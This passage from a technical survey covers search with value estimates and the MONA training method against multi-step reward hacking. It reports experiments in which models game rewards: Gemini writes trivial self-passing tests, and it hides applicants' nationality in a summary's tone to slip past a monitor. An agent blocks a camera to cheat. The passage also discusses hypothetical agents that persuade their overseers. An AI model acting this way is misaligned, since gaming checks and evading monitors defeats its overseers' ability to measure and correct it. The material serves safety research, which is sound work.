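Their main theorem assumes that the program can check finished answers exactly and that every value for a partial answer is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true one. The finished answers then come as close as desired to the correct proportions, whatever the length H, even if ε doesn't shrink as the answers grow. A run takes on the order of H²(1 + ε)⁴ moves, ignoring logarithmic factors, and may stop at an unfinished answer, so the program may need about H runs. A known modification saves roughly one factor of H.

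The factor of 1 + ε is a strict requirement for hard problems. When the true chance of success is 0.001, an estimate of 0.011 is off by only 0.01 but is 11 times the true value. A second theorem requires errors to be small only on average and drops the exact check. It needs on the order of H⁵ moves and guarantees only that the program gives most typical correct answers a reasonable share of their proper probability.

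The experiments used small models and short answers:

- In the a, b, c task with a trained critic, backtracking stayed closer to the correct proportions than forward-only sampling, and its advantage grew with length.
- A small language model had to complete sequences of 32 balanced brackets from unusual beginnings. No setting of the two standard methods tested was better in both accuracy and variety.
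- A model with 500 million parameters wrote test cases for Python code. With backtracking, the error in the distribution of their lengths fell from 92 to 70. The mix of data types and the number of distinct tests were about the same.

Backtracking generally took more computation. The implementation also stopped at the first finished answer, a stopping rule the theorems don't cover, and none of these tasks resembles a long mathematical argument.

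### When wider search finds overrated answers

Backtracking doesn't help when a wrong finished answer gets a high score, and a wider search is more likely to find such an answer. Suppose one answer in 200 is wrong but scores higher than any correct answer. A sample of 20 answers has a 10% chance of containing at least one of these, a sample of 100 has a 39% chance, and a sample of 512 has a 92% chance.

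Chen and colleagues saw signs of this on MATH-500 with the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Scorer | Search, 20 samples | Search, 100 samples | Best of 128 finished | Best of 512 finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final outcomes | 59.1% | 60.1% | 59.6% | 59.4% |
| Step correctness | 61.5% | 60.7% | 60.3% | 58.4% |
| Correctness and success | 62.3% | 62.5% | 62.4% | 63.4% |

They blame scorers that rank wrong answers above right ones. The drop in the searches is only 0.8 points, or four problems out of 500, and with a Llama model the correctness scorer did not get worse on this test. The drop among finished answers is larger and easier to believe.

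The scorer may be at fault. The last row supports this explanation, since the combined scorer kept improving, and Gan and colleagues' searches also support it. In their widest search, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a published scorer with 7 billion parameters, reached 75.8% on MATH500, compared with 61.4% for the scorer trained on human step labels. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM is larger and had much more training data. Its labels also combined a judge's verdicts with sampled completions, so its advantage may come partly from looking ahead.

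Another response is to search less. For the correctness scorer in the table, stopping at 128 finished answers instead of 512 recovers 1.9 points. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) show in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* that narrowing the search often does little harm. In the school-level problems they examined, most continuations of the same partial answer were near-duplicates. Their method tries fewer next steps when the candidates resemble one another.

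With a process reward model and an 8-billion-parameter language model, this method cut the text generated by Monte Carlo tree search on MATH-500 by 38%, while accuracy rose from 63% to 65%. In beam search, it cut generated text by 10%, and accuracy fell from 59.3% to 58%. The method removes repetition and isn't designed to detect overrated answers, so these results show that some search is wasteful but don't show that cutting it corrects the scorer's mistakes.

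## Human approval in place of an outcome-trained value estimate

Some scorers in language-model search were trained on people's judgements of whether each step was correct. A person can also judge whether a step will prove useful later, which is the kind of forecast a leaf value provides. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) trains an AI system on such forecasts. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (*MONA*, 2025) proposed the method at Google DeepMind as a safeguard against reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through behaviour its designers would not want.

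### One step of reward plus a forecast

MONA leaves out the later rewards that ordinary reinforcement learning adds up, and puts a judgment in their place:

training reward = r + A(s, a)

Here r is the immediate reward, and the approval A(s, a) is an overseer's estimate of how much action a in state s improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a group of people or another AI system. The agent learns to maximise this sum at each step separately, as if the discount factor were 0.

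MONA targets reward hacks that take several steps, where an early step earns little by itself but makes a large, undeserved reward possible later. Ordinary training reinforces the early step because of the later reward, whereas MONA reinforces it only if the overseer thinks it is a good idea. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained with MONA has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval but not later ones.

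MONA does not stop an agent from gaining by misleading the overseer within a single step, for instance by telling a user what the user wants to hear. The MONA paper argues that single actions are easier to evaluate than long plans and usually do less damage.

### Approval as a leaf value

If the approval equals the expected value of γL(s′), the discounted leaf value of the next state, MONA has the same objective as a one-step planner.

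The value horizon extends as far as the overseer's foresight. In the earlier choice between a reward of 1 now (option A) and a reward of 10 at step 8 (option B), without discounting, an overseer who foresees the later payment gives B an approval of 10. The agent then learns to choose B, even though its training counts only one step. If the overseer doesn't foresee the payment, B gets an approval of 0 and the agent learns to choose A.

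Farquhar and colleagues prove two results that match those for one-step planners. If the approval is the exact optimal value of what follows the action, the trained agent is optimal over the whole task. If the approval is the value of letting an expert continue, the agent does at least as well as the expert, as a planner using rollout improves on its base policy. They also describe a version that sums several rewards before adding the approval, which corresponds to a deeper search.

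But MONA is a training method, not a search. A planner computes leaf values whenever it chooses an action, while the MONA overseer gives approval only during training. After training, the agent acts without simulating the future or consulting the overseer.

AlphaZero's critic learned from how games ended, whereas approval must come from foresight. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in a blog post also titled *MONA*, distinguish two ways for training to take the future into account. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up later rewards, which is how it finds plans that nobody anticipated. MONA relies entirely on whoever sets the reward to consider the future when judging the action.

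### People's feedback often looks ahead already

Researchers had trained agents on people's step-by-step feedback long before MONA. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, noticed that all the earlier projects had discounted the future heavily. Most used a discount factor between 0 and 0.9. One used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away was weighted by 0.13. With a discount factor of 0, a model that predicts the trainer's feedback also serves as the value function for choosing actions.

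To test whether such short-sightedness helps, they used 19 models of human feedback from an earlier study in which people taught a simulated car to reach the top of a hill by rocking back and forth. Agents that learned from these models got the worst possible score in all 19 cases with γ = 1 and in 18 with γ = 0.99.

The cause appears to be that people praise more than they criticise. In two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive than negative feedback. An agent that circles indefinitely and collects an average reward of 0.5 per step has a discounted return of about 50 with γ = 0.99. That can easily exceed the value of reaching the goal, because reaching it ends the task and therefore the praise.

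The trainers in the first test had worked with short-sighted agents and might have given different feedback to far-sighted ones, so Knox and Stone recruited new trainers to teach agents with various discount factors (γ) in a small maze. Success again fell as γ rose. But when reaching the goal sent the agent back to the start instead of ending the task, γ = 0.99 worked well.

A trainer who praises a step because it leads towards the goal has already taken the future into account, so an agent that adds up all the later praise counts the same progress repeatedly. This would be a reason to treat human feedback as a value rather than a reward. But the trainer then has to guide every action, and an agent that knows only which moves the trainer praised can't work out a new route when someone blocks the old one.

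### Tests with language models

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments, which they chose because ordinary training was likely to produce reward hacking in them. Two use Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and have two steps each. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward from the second step also affected what the model learned about the first.

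In the programming environment, the model first writes ten tests for a coding problem. Another copy of Gemini scores them for correctness but not for how thoroughly they cover the problem. The model then writes the code and earns a reward for the share of its own tests that the code passes, minus a small penalty for length.

After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, every test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. The code could then pass every test by returning the list unchanged, which took eight fewer characters than sorting it and added 0.016 to the reward. The measured reward was high, but the code did badly on tests that the model had not written.

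The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but did better on the separate tests. It earned no reward at the first step for making the second step easy. The experimenters had instructed both models to program badly at the start because Gemini was already too good at such problems for further training to show much improvement.

In the loan environment, the model summarises a loan application, then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone. The experimenters built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicts the right decision, while income and expenses predict it 70% of the time. They wanted the model to ignore nationality, and a monitor penalises any mention of it in the summary. A right decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so the highest average reward without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

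Ordinary training produced scores well above 0.4, while the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. The model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. In one example, an applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the applicant was listed as Welsh, the summary described the debt-to-income ratio as very low. When the experimenters changed only the nationality, to English, the summary emphasized how little disposable income was left. Across the data, switching nationalities sharply reduced the model's score.

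The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and switching nationalities made little difference. The monitor contributed little to this result. In one run the experimenters accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the results barely changed. They suspect that Gemini already avoided the subject because of its earlier safety training.

### A camera, two boxes and a reproduction

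The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4 × 4 grid in which an agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. Each box pushed in adds 1 to the reward, and each step subtracts 0.01. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera with one box, pushing the other into the hole, and then pushing in the first.

The experimenters computed the approval from a policy that behaves as intended. With this approval, an agent trained one step at a time pushed in a single box, while agents that optimised over longer periods learned to block the camera. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well, but some horizons gave good results without cheating even when the errors were large. When they set the approval to zero, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all, as a planner with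 zero leaf values would.

Besides keeping an agent from discovering the trick, MONA also corrected an agent that had already learned it. When MONA training started from a policy that always blocked the camera, the agent switched to the intended behaviour.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, repackaged the published code and asked what happens when the overseer has to learn what to approve. The learned overseer used two simple statistical models, one to predict the probability of the intended behaviour and the other to predict the probability of cheating. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities. The table gives the share of episodes with each behaviour.

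| | Ordinary training | MONA, ideal overseer | MONA, best learned overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | About 1,000,000 | About 1,000,000 | 1,536 |

The first two columns come from results that the original team released, so they confirm what those data contain but don't independently repeat the training. The learned overseer's agent had less than a five-hundredth of the training, and most settings had only one run. In about 88% of episodes, the agent neither cheated nor did the task. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The result therefore doesn't show whether a learned overseer would still prevent cheating once the agent became competent.

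### Short-sighted training and short-sighted thinking

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2020 that training an agent one step at a time doesn't guarantee that it will think only one step ahead. Farquhar and colleagues treat this concern as reasonable.

Suppose the overseer's feedback for each action is exactly its optimal action value, meaning the immediate reward plus the value of the best possible continuation. An agent trained to maximize only the feedback on its current action does best by choosing the action with the highest optimal value. An agent trained in the ordinary way, to maximize the underlying rewards over time, should do the same. In chess, both agents need to find the move that gives the best chance of winning, and thinking many moves ahead is a good way to find it. The two kinds of training therefore reward the same policy and much the same thinking.

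The argument also works in reverse. Take any feedback M(s, a), whatever its source, and define a reward

R = M(s, a) − γ × (the highest M available in the next state)

When an agent is trained on R in the ordinary way, the optimal action value is then M. Suppose γ is 0.9, an action gets feedback of 5, and the best action in the next state gets 6. The reward is 5 − 0.9 × 6 = −0.4, and the action's long-run value is −0.4 + 0.9 × 6 = 5, the same as the original feedback. Every one-step training scheme of this kind therefore has a long-horizon counterpart with the same best policy.

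Ngo also objected that MONA requires a lot of foresight from the overseer. If an agent sends an email, an ordinary trainer can wait for the reply before giving a reward, but a MONA overseer has to judge immediately whether the email will help. For a difficult task, the overseer would need to understand in advance every method the agent is supposed to learn.

Rohin Shah, later one of MONA's authors, accepted that short-sighted training is unlikely to produce short-sighted thinking. Shah's defence rests on where the feedback comes from. People who write a reward function often fail to anticipate how an agent could exploit it, and a small mistake can make a disastrous plan optimal. An overseer who judges actions directly can withhold approval from a plan they wouldn't endorse, even if it would score well under the reward function. For example, an agent that earns points for collecting berries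 might do best by seizing control of all the land where they grow, but an overseer who sees it begin to do so can disapprove.

Ngo answered that an overseer who notices such a plan could just as well penalise it under ordinary training. To train a highly capable agent, the overseer also has to predict where its actions lead and judge those outcomes, which brings back many of the problems of a reward function.

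Both arguments apply to Camera Dropbox. The ideal overseer's approval came from the intended policy rather than the flawed reward that the agent was collecting. If the approval had instead been the optimal value under that flawed reward, the overseer would have approved of blocking the camera, and one-step training would have taught the agent to cheat. Cheating earns 2 for the two boxes and loses at most 0.5 over the 50 steps allowed, so its return is at least 1.5, while the honest solution's return is less than 1. Ngo's equivalence is therefore correct for feedback that accurately predicts a flawed reward, and Shah's reply depends on people giving some other kind of feedback.

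The equivalence also assumes that the agent can't influence the feedback. If an agent can act now to make its overseer rate it too highly later, ordinary training rewards that action and MONA doesn't, unless the overseer approves of it at the time.

### When approval depends on outcomes

The disagreement is therefore largely about whether approval depends on the outcomes of the agent's actions. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan environment by replacing the judgment about the summary with the result of a decision that an unchanging copy of the model made from it. The model that wrote the summaries had no later version of itself to cooperate with, but it quickly learned to influence the copy through its tone. Nationality again affected the decisions, although the training was still short-sighted.

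Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe. Most of this ranking is still untested in realistic tasks.

| How the overseer judges an action | Main limitation or risk |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help the overseer finish the task | The overseer must be able to carry out the whole plan |
| Predicts how useful it will be if the agent continues | The overseer must see why it helps |
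| Relies on a more powerful predictor | The predictor may foresee a high reward without revealing that it comes from cheating |
| Finishes the task in a simulator and scores the result | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Nearly the same incentives as ordinary training |
| Lets the agent finish in reality and adds up the rewards | Identical to ordinary training |

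The third row shows why an accurate forecast can be dangerous. If traders in a prediction market bet on how much reward a loan summary will lead to, some may notice that its tone reveals the applicant's nationality and correctly predict a high score. An overseer who sees only the price then approves the summary, which rewards the hack. As the market becomes more accurate, its price approaches the optimal value under the flawed reward, which is the case where Ngo's equivalence applies.

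Farquhar and colleagues originally listed prediction markets as one possible source of approval, but warned about this problem. They have since ruled out highly accurate outcome predictors, because approval should reflect consequences that a trusted person can understand and endorse. The overseer can still observe some results. For an agent that uses a computer, Shah recommends letting the overseer see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click, to avoid simple mistakes.

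Foresight alone may not keep an overseer independent. Ngo described an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda. The overseer has to imagine the rest of the book to judge the first paragraph, and the propaganda they imagine could persuade them. An overseer who predicts too little detail to be persuaded may also predict too little to supervise complicated work, such as designing a rocket. It is an open question how often an overseer could predict enough to supervise such work without being persuaded, and none of the three environments tests this.

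### What the agent can no longer learn

This protection also keeps the agent from learning good plans that its overseer can't recognise as good. The standard example is move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Top players at first thought it was a mistake, and only later understood that it was brilliant. An overseer who shared their first judgment would have withheld approval, so MONA would have discouraged the move. A critic trained on finished games can learn that such a move wins even if no expert can explain why.

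A MONA agent can still surpass its overseer in some ways. Recognising a good action is often easier than thinking of one, and an agent can work faster than a person or explain an unfamiliar idea before the overseer judges it. In both language-model environments, the agent got better at the intended task during training.

MONA might also lose some of what agents gain from ordinary training. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compares language-model agents before and after such training on tasks with many steps. The training mainly helped agents recover from errors and keep going on long tasks, and did not consistently improve individual actions. An overseer could approve of good recoveries too, but would have to recognise them without seeing whether they eventually worked. The study didn't test approval-based training, so it can't show how much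 of this benefit MONA would keep.

A larger step gives the agent more freedom to find good solutions but also more room to cheat within the step. In the programming environment, the model sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, a hack that fits in a single step. The penalty for long code removed the incentive to do this. Farquhar and colleagues advise using the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, which may be short for a very capable agent.

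The 2025 MONA paper intends the method for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate reliably. It did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time because monitoring them and fixing reward hacks seemed sufficient. The paper also warns that MONA offers no guarantee even when people can't evaluate plans reliably, since every step towards a harmful result might look like the best choice when the overseer judges it.
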